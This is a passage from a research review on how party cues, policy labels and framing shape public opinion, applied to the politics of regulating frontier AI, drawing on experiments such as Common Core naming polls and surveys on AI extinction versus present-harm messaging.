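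Yet in the first three experiments, students rated party as a minor influence on their own opinions, much less important than the details of the proposal. Asking voters why they support an AI rule is therefore a poor way to find out whether they are following their party.

A voter who hears about a testing rule for AI models could imagine engineers catching a dangerous flaw or officials delaying a useful product for no reason, and her party's position may determine which she imagines.

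### Longer descriptions and a broader public

*Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock, 2011) also varied both what a policy did and which party supported it, but reached a more hopeful conclusion. Party cues still had an effect, but when people had a reasonable amount of information about a policy, its content affected their opinions at least as much as the parties' positions did.

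Cohen had picked students with strong partisan views, who are probably the most likely to follow their party. Bullock's participants were a broader group of adults, and he gave them longer descriptions of the policy, so they had more content to respond to. A bigger contrast between policies can't explain Bullock's result, because Cohen's plans were already more extreme than any policy in force.

The quotations from politicians in Cohen's reports don't explain much either. In a small follow-up with 29 liberals, Cohen left out the quotations and gave only the percentages. Average support for the generous plan was 5.20 when the report didn't mention the parties and 4.07 when it added that Democrats opposed the plan.

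Bullock's result describes what people do once they have information about a policy. Few voters will read a long article about an AI bill, so in ordinary politics they are less likely to weigh the bill's content against the party cue.

The influence of party cues also depends on the kind of policy. Chong and Mullinix (2019), in *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues*, asked Americans about taxes, preschool funding and unemployment benefits. People found it hardest to tell the liberal proposal from the conservative one on taxes, and easiest on unemployment benefits. Party cues influenced them more on taxes than on unemployment benefits. Parties were also less able to change position without losing supporters when people received more information about a policy.

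This doesn't resolve the disagreement between Cohen and Bullock, because Cohen's students followed their party even on welfare, which is about as easy to classify as any issue. But it suggests that party cues could strongly influence views on AI rules, since hardly anyone could say whether it is liberal or conservative to make a company report the theft of a model within a fixed time.

### Arguments when the parties are far apart

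*How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, 2013) reports experiments on how the distance between the parties changes which arguments people find persuasive. Participants read strong or weak arguments on each side of a debate about oil and gas drilling or immigration. Some read only the arguments. Others also learned that the parties took opposite sides, and that they were either not far apart or starkly divided.

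People who did not hear that the parties were starkly divided tended to side with the stronger argument, even if their party was on the other side. People who did hear this followed their party, however weak its argument, and were more confident in their opinions although they had relied less on the substance. Everyone read about the same policies, so a good argument for an AI rule may lose much of its force once people see the rule as a fight between the parties.

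A later and broader experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) gives more reason for optimism. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, they tested 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, with about 4,500 Americans. Some participants also learned that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message. The leader's position often moved opinion more than the message did. But the messages were about as persuasive to people who knew their leader disagreed as to people who didn't.

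Rand, in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, explains that people treated the cue and the argument as separate pieces of evidence and combined them. In other words, their effects add up:

support = starting support + effect of the argument + effect of the cue.

Suppose 50 percent of a party's voters support a testing rule, a good argument for the rule adds 4 points, and their leader's opposition subtracts 10. Support would be 40 percent with the leader's opposition alone and 44 percent with both the opposition and the argument. The argument adds 4 points whether or not the leader opposes the rule, but that isn't enough to offset the leader's opposition.

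The pattern was similar across issues and demographic groups. Brailey and Kelly (2024) repeated the main analysis in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and got the same results, which held up under several additional checks.

This result is hard to reconcile fully with the findings of Druckman and colleagues, who tested competing arguments on two issues, whereas Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested one-sided messages on 24. Because it covered more issues, the later experiment is the better guide to whether a single argument can still persuade people when their party's leader opposes it. But its participants learned only the leader's position, without the talking points that partisan media usually supply. In a real campaign against an AI bill, voters would also hear arguments against the bill and be told that the parties were far apart, which is closer to the conditions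 in the experiment by Druckman and colleagues.

### Cue effects in ordinary news

Most party cue experiments use short texts, written by researchers, that state the party's position explicitly. Real news reports usually contain more about the policy, and their party cues are subtler or more ambiguous. In *The effect of real-news party cues*, Skytte (2025) therefore took 70 real news articles about political proposals and prepared two versions of each, one with the party cues and one without. He showed them to representative samples totalling 12,177 Americans. The cues had mostly modest effects on opinions of the proposals.

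*Do Party Cues Matter in Real-World News?*, an earlier conference abstract, describes a very similar design with Associated Press articles. Besides being more realistic, averaging over many articles makes the result less dependent on any one case. A researcher who writes one article about one policy may happen to pick a case where cues are unusually strong, as Cohen may have done with welfare.

Cue effects also fade. *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* covered five issues, including foreign aid, a sales tax on online purchases and congressional audits of the Federal Reserve. Only some respondents learned where Barack Obama and Donald Trump stood on an issue. The cue moved opinion towards the party's position by 0.27 standard deviations at first and by 0.13 in a follow-up survey, according to the study's *Appendix*.

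A standard deviation measures how widely opinions are spread. A shift of 0.27 standard deviations would take a person from the middle of the group to a position closer to her party's line than about 61 percent of the group. A shift of 0.13 would take her past about 55 percent. The effect in Cohen's small follow-up without quotations works out at roughly 1.2 standard deviations, more than four times the 0.27 shift. Part of the difference is probably due to his choice of committed partisans as participants. They have more loyalty to act on, and their opinions are less spread out because they resemble one another, so the same change counts as more standard deviations.

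An effect that halves may still matter in politics, because people hear their party's position repeatedly. A single statement from a senator about an AI bill is unlikely to shape anyone's opinion for long if nobody repeats it.

### Whether people need facts or effort

Many political scientists think people use party cues as heuristics, the shortcuts Popkin described. If so, people should rely on cues less when they have better information, when they think harder, or both. Comparing knowledgeable people with everyone else, as Cohen did, can't settle the question, because the two groups differ in more than knowledge.

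In two large experiments with American adults, Tappin and McKay (2026, *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*) gave some participants factual details about policies and got others to put more mental effort into their answers. The policy details reduced the influence of party cues, but effort by itself did not.

The result about effort fits Cohen's finding that students could read carefully and still follow their party. A person who thinks hard about a rule she knows nothing about has only the party cue to go on. But Cohen's students had plenty of details about the policy, which is harder to reconcile with the result about information, unless strong partisans are an exception.

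The effect of policy information varied by issue, and its cause is uncertain. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) notes that some people may use the details to judge the policy, while others may search them for signs of what people like themselves are supposed to think. A voter who reads that an AI law creates a new government office might weigh the cost of the office, or she might conclude that the law is a Democratic one. The party cue would matter less to her in both cases, but the law's design would have won or lost her support on its merits only in the first.

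Warning people about party cues may reduce the cues' influence more than asking people to think harder. An account hosted by the University at Buffalo describes an experiment in which some participants read a warning that cues can bias their judgement. The warning reduced the effect of a party's endorsement by 13.8 percentage points among Republicans and by a less certain 6 points among Democrats. The experiment also found that, on some policies that get little public attention, cues were strong enough to reverse the majority view among a party's supporters.

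### Rules on which the parties have not settled

All this research concerns subjects such as welfare, drilling and foreign aid, so applying it to frontier AI means reasoning by analogy. Most Americans know roughly where the parties stand on welfare, so even participants who receive no cue in an experiment have already had one from years of news, which makes the measured effect of a cue smaller. But few people know where either party stands on incident reporting for AI companies, so the first prominent endorsement would give them new information and could move opinion more than Skytte's modest average effect suggests.

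New vaccines are a closer comparison to AI rules than welfare is, because both are technical and people must judge them before having much experience of them. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) describes an experiment in which American adults read about a novel vaccine. Misinformation made people think it more harmful, with no significant difference between the parties. A correction reduced this fear only when it came from leaders of a person's own party. If AI rules are similar, a false rumour that a testing law bans small companies from building models could spread among voters of both parties, and a Democratic senator's denial might reassure only Democrats.

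The other party's messages can also sway voters whose own party is silent. *Party cues in the news* describes an experiment with almost 3,000 Americans in which messages about climate change from Democratic leaders made Republicans more sceptical of it. Republican voters could turn against an AI rule in the same way, simply because prominent Democrats were the first to support it.

Supporters of an AI rule therefore have reason to look for sponsors in both parties. *Consensus is a Cue for Quality* (2024) tested how a party's voters react when the other party supports their side's proposal. The voters tended to take this support as a sign that the policy was good, rather than that their own party had compromised its values.

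The form of bipartisan support may matter too. Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, in *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, found that people reasoned less along party lines about an energy law when some members of each party supported it. Support from both parties as a whole did not have this effect, possibly because a voter can still follow her own party when both are united behind a law, but has no clear line to follow when her party is split. A few early sponsors from each party may therefore do more to keep attention on an AI rule's content than a joint statement from party leaders.

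If leaders take opposing sides, the evidence suggests it is better to tell people what the rule requires. Voters can judge a rule described as "companies must report the theft of a model within 15 days", but if it is described as "responsible AI oversight", they know little beyond who supports it. The specific wording may lose some voters, because people who learn what a rule does can decide they dislike it.

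An experiment on AI could measure this directly. Researchers would describe the same reporting duty in one sentence to some people and in a full page to others. They would then randomly assign each person to hear that Republican leaders support it, that Democratic leaders support it, that some members of each party support it, or nothing about its supporters. If the endorsements changed people's support a lot after one sentence but only a little after a full page, voters would be using party to fill a gap in their knowledge. If the endorsements had just as large an effect after a full page, the measure would already be well on the way to absorption, and better drafting would do little to win support.

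## Policy labels that overshadowed the policy

Researchers running party cue experiments tell people who supports a policy, but in ordinary politics people may be able to infer this from the policy's name alone. Pollsters measure the effect of a name in a similar way, by asking one random group about the policy by name and another about a description of the same policy that omits the name.

### The Common Core with and without its name

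The Common Core State Standards set out what American pupils should know in mathematics and English in each school year. Associations of state governors and state school chiefs commissioned them, and 46 states had adopted them by the time *Rift Emerges in GOP on Common Core* (Klein, 2012) described the first signs of trouble.

From 2014, the education policy journal Education Next put two versions of a question to random groups in its yearly national survey. One version named the Common Core. The other asked about "standards for reading and math that are the same across the states". Education Next's *Trends in the EdNext Survey* (2021) gives the percentages in favour:

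| Year | Republicans, named | Republicans, unnamed | Democrats, named | Democrats, unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 43 | 68 | 63 | 69 |
| 2015 | 37 | 50 | 57 | 58 |
| 2016 | 35 | 53 | 49 | 58 |
| 2017 | 32 | 64 | 49 | 61 |
| 2018 | 38 | 58 | 52 | 64 |
| 2019 | 46 | 67 | 52 | 66 |
| 2020 | 36 | 56 | 49 | 52 |
| 2021 | 31 | 57 | 54 | 62 |

The parties were never more than 8 points apart without the name, but with it the gap was 13 to 23 points in every year except 2019, when it was 6. The name also reduced support for the standards among Democrats, but usually by much less than among Republicans.

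The idea itself also became less popular. Between 2014 and 2015, support for the unnamed standards fell by 18 points among Republicans and 11 among Democrats. The level of support also depends on the rest of the question. Education Next told both groups that states would use the standards to hold schools accountable, an idea most Americans like. WFSU (2014) reports that a rival 2014 poll without that wording found 33 percent in favour of the Common Core, compared with Education Next's 53 percent. This casts doubt on the totals but not on the difference between Education Next's two groups, since both heard about accountability.

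Teachers reacted much less to the name. Their support for the Common Core fell from 76 percent in 2013 to 46 percent in 2014, but only 53 percent supported the standards that year when they were described without the name. In every later survey, the name made a difference of 8 points or less. Teachers had to work with the standards and the new tests, and many feared that states would use the test results to judge them. They knew enough to object to the policy itself, or to how states were carrying it out.

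### How the governors' standards became "Obamacore"

Republicans had long campaigned for common standards, and governors of both parties supported them. *Parallel Play in the Education Sandbox* (McGuinn and Supovitz, 2016) describes how supporters kept the standards out of political argument by presenting them as the work of experts and governors. Most states adopted the standards in 2010 with little debate. Few Americans knew what they were, and supporters mistook the lack of controversy for approval.

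The federal government did not require states to adopt the standards, but it encouraged them to do so. The Obama administration gave adopting states an advantage in competing for a $4 billion education fund, made adoption the easiest way to get relief from an older school law, and spent $360 million on new tests to match the standards. Opponents therefore had some justification for presenting the standards as a federal programme, even though states had written them.

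President Obama then took some of the credit in his 2012 re-election campaign. Klein reports that Utah's school superintendent, who supported the standards, thought this helped people who suspected a federal takeover make their case. A conservative activist in the state was already calling the standards "Obama Core". That year the Supreme Court largely upheld Obama's health law, and McGuinn and Supovitz describe conservative organisers turning from fighting "Obamacare" to fighting "Obamacore".

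In April 2013, the Republican National Committee condemned the Common Core standards as a "nationwide straitjacket on academic freedom and achievement" (Education Next, *The RNC on the CCSSI, OMG!*). Prominent Republicans such as Jeb Bush and Mitch Daniels still supported them (The Washington Times, 2013). But support among Republican voters fell to 43 percent in 2014, from either 57 or 64 percent the year before (Education Next's accounts differ). Support among Democrats barely changed.

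The dispute was fiercest in Louisiana, where the Republican governor, Bobby Jindal, first supported the standards and later went to court to stop them. Education Next's *Partisanship and Public Opinion on the Common Core*, by Michael Henderson and Martin West, reports a 2015 survey of the state that repeated the name experiment. When the question left out the name "Common Core," 71 percent of Republicans and 72 percent of Democrats supported common standards, but when it included the name, support was 22 percent among Republicans and 57 percent among Democrats.

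The dispute made more people feel familiar with the Common Core, but they learned little about it. In one random group of Louisianans, 43 percent correctly agreed that the state and its school districts chose the textbooks, while in another, 59 percent wrongly agreed that the federal government chose them. Many people seem to have accepted whichever statement they heard.

Dislike of Obama probably accounts for much of the partisan gap over the standards. In a 2015 poll of 2,350 California voters, Republicans had 90 percent higher odds than Democrats of opposing the standards, after adjusting for characteristics such as age and ethnicity. After also adjusting for approval of Obama, their odds were 29 percent higher. A one-time poll can't rule out that people disliked Obama and the standards for the same reason, such as a general distrust of federal power.

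Democrats have reacted to a name in the same way. No Child Left Behind was a school law that had support from both parties but came to be associated with President George W. Bush. Education Next's *Political Polarization Needlessly Divides the Public on Common Core and NCLB* reports that in 2007, 69 percent of Democrats wanted to renew the law with few or no changes when the question did not name it, but only 48 percent did when it was named. Republican support was 71 percent without the name and 72 percent with it.

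Several states kept most of the Common Core but dropped the name. Indiana repealed the standards and replaced them with very similar ones, partly to remain eligible for federal money. Renaming a policy can protect its content, but it can also reduce trust. The Indiana campaigners who had demanded repeal noticed that little had changed and felt cheated.

### "Obamacare" and the Affordable Care Act

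The Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act of 2010 expanded public insurance for people on low incomes, subsidised private insurance for others, and stopped insurers from turning away people who were already ill. KFF Health News' *Rebranding 'Obamacare'* describes the law's name as designed by committee and too long to catch on, which left room for others to rename it. Opponents popularised "Obamacare", and Obama later used it himself.

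Several pollsters put the two names to random groups, with these results in percent:

| Poll | Answer | "Affordable Care Act" | "Obamacare" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC, 2013 | Support | 22 | 29 |
| CNBC, 2013 | Oppose | 37 | 46 |
| Fox News, 2013 | Unfavourable | 55 | 60 |
| Fox News, 2013 | Unfavourable, Republicans only | 75 | 83 |
| Gallup, 2013 | Approve | 45 | 38 |
| Morning Consult, 2017 | Strongly disapprove, Republicans only | about 60 | 80 |

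Legally Sociable's *Wording matters* (2013) reports a CNBC poll in which "Obamacare" had both more supporters and more opponents than the "ACA". Truthdig's *Poll Pits Obamacare vs. the Affordable Care Act* reports that three in ten people said they didn't know enough about the "ACA" to have an opinion. Obama's name gave them something to judge, but the balance between support and opposition barely changed. The poll had only 812 respondents, so these differences are only slightly larger than chance would produce.

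The other polls suggest that Obama's name made the law somewhat less popular. MPR News' *'Obamacare' or 'Affordable Care Act'?* (2013) gives the Fox News results. Gallup's *What's in a Name?* describes the most careful test, which put each of four versions of a question to more than 1,700 people. Approval was highest, at 45 percent, when the question used the official name and didn't mention Obama. It was 41 percent when the question added that Obama had signed the law, and also when the question used neither name.

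The law's official name also affected support. A 2014 Morning Consult poll asked half its sample about expanding public insurance "as encouraged under the Affordable Care Act". Only 36 percent of Republicans in that group said yes, according to The New Republic's *Survey*. *Americans Like Obamacare — Just Don't Call it "Obamacare"* (2014) reports that mentioning the law lowered Republican support by 15 points.

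In January 2017, 17 percent of Americans thought Obamacare and the Affordable Care Act were different policies, and another 18 percent weren't sure, according to *One-Third Don't Know Obamacare and Affordable Care Act Are the Same* (Dropp and Nyhan, 2017). The confusion was greatest among people under 30 and those earning less than $50,000, who had much to lose if Congress repealed the law.

Republicans were less confused than average. Fortune (2017) reports that 72 percent of them knew Obamacare and the Affordable Care Act were the same law. Yet in NPR's *Obamacare And Affordable Care Act Are The Same* (2017), the pollster Kyle Dropp said that Republicans' strong disapproval was about 20 points higher for "Obamacare" than for the "Affordable Care Act". The 28 percent who didn't know could explain the whole gap, but only if most of them changed their answer with the name. Otherwise, some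 Republicans who knew it was the same law must still have disapproved more strongly of "Obamacare".

### The health law's recovery

The law eventually became popular. In the Kaiser Family Foundation's tracking poll, unfavourable views mostly outnumbered favourable ones until early 2017. By 2024, about six in ten adults had a favourable view, although most Republicans still did not.

Opinion of the law improved clearly only in 2017, when a Republican president and Congress tried to repeal it. Millions of people had gained insurance, but the main benefits began in 2014, so they don't explain the timing on their own. In the years between, people could receive a benefit without crediting the law for it. Very few Republicans told Kaiser's pollsters in 2014 that it had helped their families. The repeal attempt put the benefits in the news and gave people a reason to ask what they would lose.

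Obama also left office in 2017, which may have weakened the link between the law and its sponsor. That same year, Congress voted to abolish the fine for going without insurance, one of the law's least popular parts. The benefits probably mattered, because without them the threat of repeal would have alarmed few people, but the timing suggests they weren't enough by themselves.

This recovery would be hard to repeat with rules for frontier AI. A patient can say that she has insurance because of the health law, but if a safety test prevents a disaster, nobody can identify the people it saved, even when the testing rule is threatened with repeal.

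### The same surcharge as a tax and as an offset

Unlike the other two labels, "carbon tax" names no programme or politician and describes the policy fairly accurately. In 2010, psychologists reported three online experiments on the effect of renaming a charge for carbon emissions.

In the first, 245 Americans chose between identical products at two prices. One flight from New York to Los Angeles cost $345, for instance, and the other cost $352 because it included a charge to fund cuts in carbon dioxide. Some participants read that the charge was a carbon tax and others that it was a carbon offset. The explanation of its purpose also differed by a sentence, so the second experiment, with 337 people, changed only the word. These are the percentages who chose the dearer option:

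| Party | First experiment, offset | First experiment, tax | Second experiment, offset | Second experiment, tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 56 | 50 | 64 | 62 |
| Independents | 49 | 28 | 63 | 37 |
| Republicans | 53 | 13 | 58 | 26 |

The parties hardly differed when the policy was called an offset, but they were far apart when it was called a tax, because Republicans and independents turned against it while Democrats barely reacted to the word.

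The psychologists explain this with query theory, the idea that people choose by asking themselves questions in sequence. A traveller might ask why she should buy the more expensive ticket, and then why she should buy the cheaper one. She thinks of more reasons in answer to the first question, because recalling them makes it harder to recall reasons for the other choice. A label affects the choice by determining which question comes first. If the word "tax" puts her off, she starts with the reasons for the cheaper ticket.

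To test this, the psychologists asked people in the second experiment to list their thoughts as they chose, and scored the order with the formula

score = 2(C − E) / n.

In a person's list of n thoughts, E is the median position of those that favour the more expensive ticket, and C is the median position of those that favour the cheaper one. If someone lists two reasons for the more expensive ticket and then two for the cheaper one, E is 1.5, C is 3.5 and the score is 2 × (3.5 − 1.5) / 4 = 1. The reverse order gives −1. Under the tax label, Democrats scored highest, followed by independents and then Republicans. Under the offset label, the three groups did not differ significantly.

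People might list reasons for a choice they have already made, so in the third experiment the psychologists told 316 people which reasons to list first. The party difference over the tax appeared when people followed their natural order and disappeared when they reversed it. But only 46 percent of Republicans who were told to begin with reasons for the taxed ticket did so, and the main analysis left out those who did not. The Republicans who complied may have disliked taxes less to begin with, so this is weaker evidence than a fully random comparison would be.

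The experiments are also better evidence about shopping than about legislation. When participants in the first one rated whether the charge should be compulsory, the label's effect among people who weren't Democrats was about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with at least 1.3 for their choices of product. Some participants may also have had good reason to treat the labels differently. A traveller can take "offset" to mean a payment that cancels the emissions from her own flight, and "tax" to mean money that a government might later spend on something else.

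### What made the labels stick

All three labels connected the policy to a dispute that people already cared about. "Tax" had divided the parties long before anyone proposed taxing carbon. The Common Core became part of the dispute over federal power and then the one over Obama. That connection mattered more than having a politician's name in the label, since "Common Core" and "carbon tax" don't include one.

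People linked a policy to a political side faster when it had a named sponsor. The link was also harder to break, because people who knew nothing else about the policy already had an opinion of the sponsor. A policy can acquire such a sponsor after it has passed, as the Common Core did. Governors wrote the standards, but the public came to see President Obama as their sponsor because he praised and funded them.

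The visibility and timing of a policy's costs and benefits help explain how long a hostile label lasts. A carbon tax appears in the price of a ticket, while its benefit is a slightly cooler climate decades later. Parents could see new tests and unfamiliar homework, but better standards might take years to improve a child's education. In both cases, people had little experience of the benefits to contradict the label. The health law also had visible costs, but it gave many people benefits they could recognise and fear losing.

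This makes the name of an AI rule less important than it seems. Governments can take "safety" out of an AI testing institute's name, as the United States and Britain have done, but they can't stop opponents from linking its work to an existing fight over regulation or federal power. Supporters have more control over who pays for a measure, who claims credit for it and whether the public hears what it requires before a campaign begins.

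### When opponents answer back

Label experiments may exaggerate the power of names because participants usually read one label and answer at once, without hearing the opposing side. Political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman have studied how people respond to rival frames, which are ways of presenting an issue that give some considerations more weight than others. In their earlier experiments, opposing frames of similar strength tended to cancel each other out. When people heard them at different times, many were swayed by the most recent one because the effect of the first had faded.

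The effect of a reply depends on the audience. Chong and Druckman's *Counter-Framing Effects* found that people who were motivated to form strong opinions when they first heard about an issue tended to defend those opinions against later frames. Other people are easier to persuade, but they are also more likely to change their minds again.

This objection is strongest against the carbon experiments, because nobody told the participants that an "offset" was a tax by another name, as an opponent surely would in a campaign. Washington State offers a rough real-world test. Its voters rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and, after a large campaign funded by oil companies, a "carbon fee" in 2018. The two proposals also would have spent the money differently, so the votes don't isolate the effect of the name, but the milder name clearly wasn't enough to get the second measure passed.

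The health law's names had fairly small effects on the public as a whole. The 7-point difference Gallup found would matter in a close election, but it is much smaller than the rise in support that followed the attempt to repeal the law.

Both sides had argued about the Common Core in public for years, yet its name still lowered Republican support for the standards by 26 points in 2021. In Louisiana, where the argument was loudest, the name lowered support by 49 points. The public argument had created this effect. In 2013, when few people had heard of the standards, a majority of Republicans supported them by name.

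A pollster who tested the name of a new AI law today might likewise find that the name makes no difference. That would show only that it doesn't yet mean anything to most people. To detect a change, the pollster would have to repeat the test as the law gains sponsors and opponents.

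## Survey experiments on how AI is framed

In the label experiments, researchers changed the name of a policy. In a framing experiment, they change how they present the issue itself, for instance by describing AI as a source of new jobs or as a threat to existing ones.

Researchers can then ask how people feel about AI, whether they want governments to act, or whether they support a particular rule. A message that changes answers to one of these questions may have little effect on answers to the others.

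### What people know about how AI works

In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, asked 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy how large language models such as ChatGPT work. They offered three answers: the models use prediction techniques, they follow a predefined set of rules, or they have a form of intelligence that replicates how the human brain works. Respondents could earn a small payment for answering correctly, but only 24 percent chose the correct answer, prediction.

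Random guessing would have produced 33 percent, which means many people had a wrong idea of how the models work rather than simply not knowing. The question is a little unfair, since the brain loosely inspired the engineers who designed these systems. But the belief that a chatbot follows fixed rules could affect how people judge a safety law. If a model worked that way, its developer could predict its behavior by reading the rules, and testing it before release would seem unnecessary.

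*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide from the FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that researches public communication, describes other common assumptions. Many people see AI as an objective tool, so when it causes harm, they blame the person who used it rather than the company that built it, and so tend to underestimate the need to regulate the industry. Many also see AI as the opposite of humanity and think it operates far more independently of people than it does.

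People also seem to treat very different technologies as one thing. In an experiment reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), some Americans read about AI that saves energy in buildings. They became more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, even though chatbots don't save energy in buildings. Bad news about data centres could similarly increase support for testing frontier models, even among people who know nothing about the tests.

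### Three speeches about jobs

Battiston and colleagues asked participants knowledge questions, then showed most of them a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In a third statement, the politician called the future uncertain, combined both sets of predictions and promised both kinds of policy. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so they probably followed it more closely than most voters follow a speech.

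The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and had participants give their reasons. In the control group, which read no statement, 64 percent wanted intervention. The table gives the difference each statement made, in percentage points:

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
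| Optimistic | -2.6 | -2.9 | -3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | -3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant change |

Of the three statements, the balanced one is closest to a real debate, where people hear both sides. If the two sides had counted equally, its effect on demand for intervention should have been about halfway between the effects of the other two, or +2. It was +4.0, which suggests that the bad news affected people somewhat more than the good news. However, intervention can also include subsidising AI companies, so a yes doesn't always mean that someone wants to restrain them.

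Participants could also say that they would sign one of three real Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. In the control group, 45 percent were willing to sign one. The optimistic statement lowered that share, mainly by reducing willingness to sign the pessimistic petition. The balanced statement also lowered it, by reducing willingness to sign the optimistic petition.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, which fits the results for two of the three statements. The pessimistic statement, which is closest to what a campaign for AI rules would use, persuaded more people that politicians should act but did not change people's willingness to sign.

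About 43 percent of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3 percent signed when they reached the link at the end of the survey. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one. The researchers could not match signatures to statements, so the petition effects in the table show only intentions to sign.

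The statements also reduced polarization, which Battiston and colleagues measured by how many people chose the optimistic or pessimistic petition over the balanced one. Among people willing to sign a petition, the balanced petition's share rose by 3.9 points after the optimistic statement and by 6.1 points after the balanced one. The optimistic politician mostly reassured pessimists and the pessimistic one mostly worried optimists, so the two groups moved closer together. Left-wing and right-wing participants responded alike, but polarization increased in some groups, including people over 65 and people who already disliked technology.

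Two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on their policy views. But with roughly 750 people in each group, the follow-up could easily have missed a three-point effect. The original shifts may therefore have halved, as party cue effects did in the panel study, rather than vanished.

### Whether a result from 2024 still holds

Battiston and colleagues finished collecting answers on 4 November 2024, the day before the US presidential election. They wanted to explain why AI had not become a major political issue. They thought politicians had little reason to take a firm stand because most people held moderate opinions and nobody knew who would gain or lose from AI.

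AI was still a minor issue in mid-2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, in which the public ranked the use of AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. By the 2026 midterm elections, campaign groups in the United States were spending heavily on AI. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of it (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

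A speech about AI by a politician with no party was believable in 2024, but voters who hear one now will usually know who is speaking and which side they are on. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, 86 percent of Democrats disapproved of Trump's handling of AI policy, compared with 18 percent of Republicans. The parties were much closer on a question that left out the president, with 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans prioritising safety over innovation in AI. Ortutay and Sanders also report that few Americans think either party has an advantage on AI.

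The finding that worrying messages increase demand for government action probably still holds, since Brodeur and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025. The finding on polarization is less likely to hold, because it depended on people listening to a politician who challenged their view of AI, and the research on party cues suggests they would be less open to a real politician from the other party. The low score on how language models work may also be out of date, although using a chatbot every day doesn't teach anyone how it produces its answers.

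### Extinction and present harms

Campaigners for frontier AI rules often warn that AI could cause human extinction. Critics reply that this warning distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this objection in three experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

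Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about catastrophic risks from AI, another about its present harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. Whatever they had read, people thought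 present harms were more likely than existential ones, but about equally serious if they happened.

This is good evidence that individuals can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, where a committee that spends its hearings on extinction has less time to discuss discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see human qualities in AI, similarly notes that the result leaves open how extinction warnings affect funding and regulators' attention.

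Framing AI around present harms may reduce fear of catastrophe more than framing it around catastrophe reduces concern about present harms. The FrameWorks Institute recommends defining AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, and saying that it isn't aware or conscious as humans are. In focus groups and interviews, this definition seemed to reassure people who had feared that AI could take over, and their attention shifted to what humans should do with the technology. The institute considers this a success because it wants people to think about bias and social justice.

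The same effect is a drawback for anyone who wants rules against losing control of AI. The reassurance also rests on a weak inference, since a program can act outside its operators' control without being conscious. The evidence comes from small groups, including six discussions with six people each, so the effect on the wider public could differ.

The FrameWorks Institute also ran three larger survey experiments, with 7,867 American adults, between July 2022 and March 2023, according to its methods supplement. The first took place before ChatGPT's release. Two messages raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm. Describing AI as echoing society's biases raised it by 1.75 percent compared with the control group, and describing AI as echoing the interests of people in power raised it by 6.5 percent. Messages about the people who design and run AI lowered agreement that AI doesn't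 need humans by 4 to 6 percent. The surveys also asked about policies, such as independent audits of training data and a right to sue AI companies, but the effects the institute publishes to support its advice are on people's understanding of AI.

### Messages that move people to act

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people to compare their power to mobilize. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. These explanations come from earlier psychology research, and a ranking of messages cannot show which is right. Most of the team work in advocacy or communications, so they have a stake in the subject but also a practical reason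 to want an accurate answer.

A message can fail to mobilize people who agree with it. Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others.

That worry could help supporters of frontier rules, but these experiments don't show how well a message about misuse would work. Hoes and Gilardi treat harmful uses such as deepfakes as present harms, and contrast them with AI escaping human control. A terrorist using a model to design a biological weapon fits neither category, because it is both misuse and a possible catastrophe.

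Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will create public demand for broader measures against AI's risks, which is possible, but their test does not establish it. A parent alarmed about children's attachment to chatbots has good reason to support age limits but no obvious reason to care whether developers test their models for dangerous knowledge of biology. As with the state laws on hiring and insurance, how campaigners define the problem affects which rule seems to solve it. Campaigners who make AI more salient may therefore build support for a different bill from the one they want.

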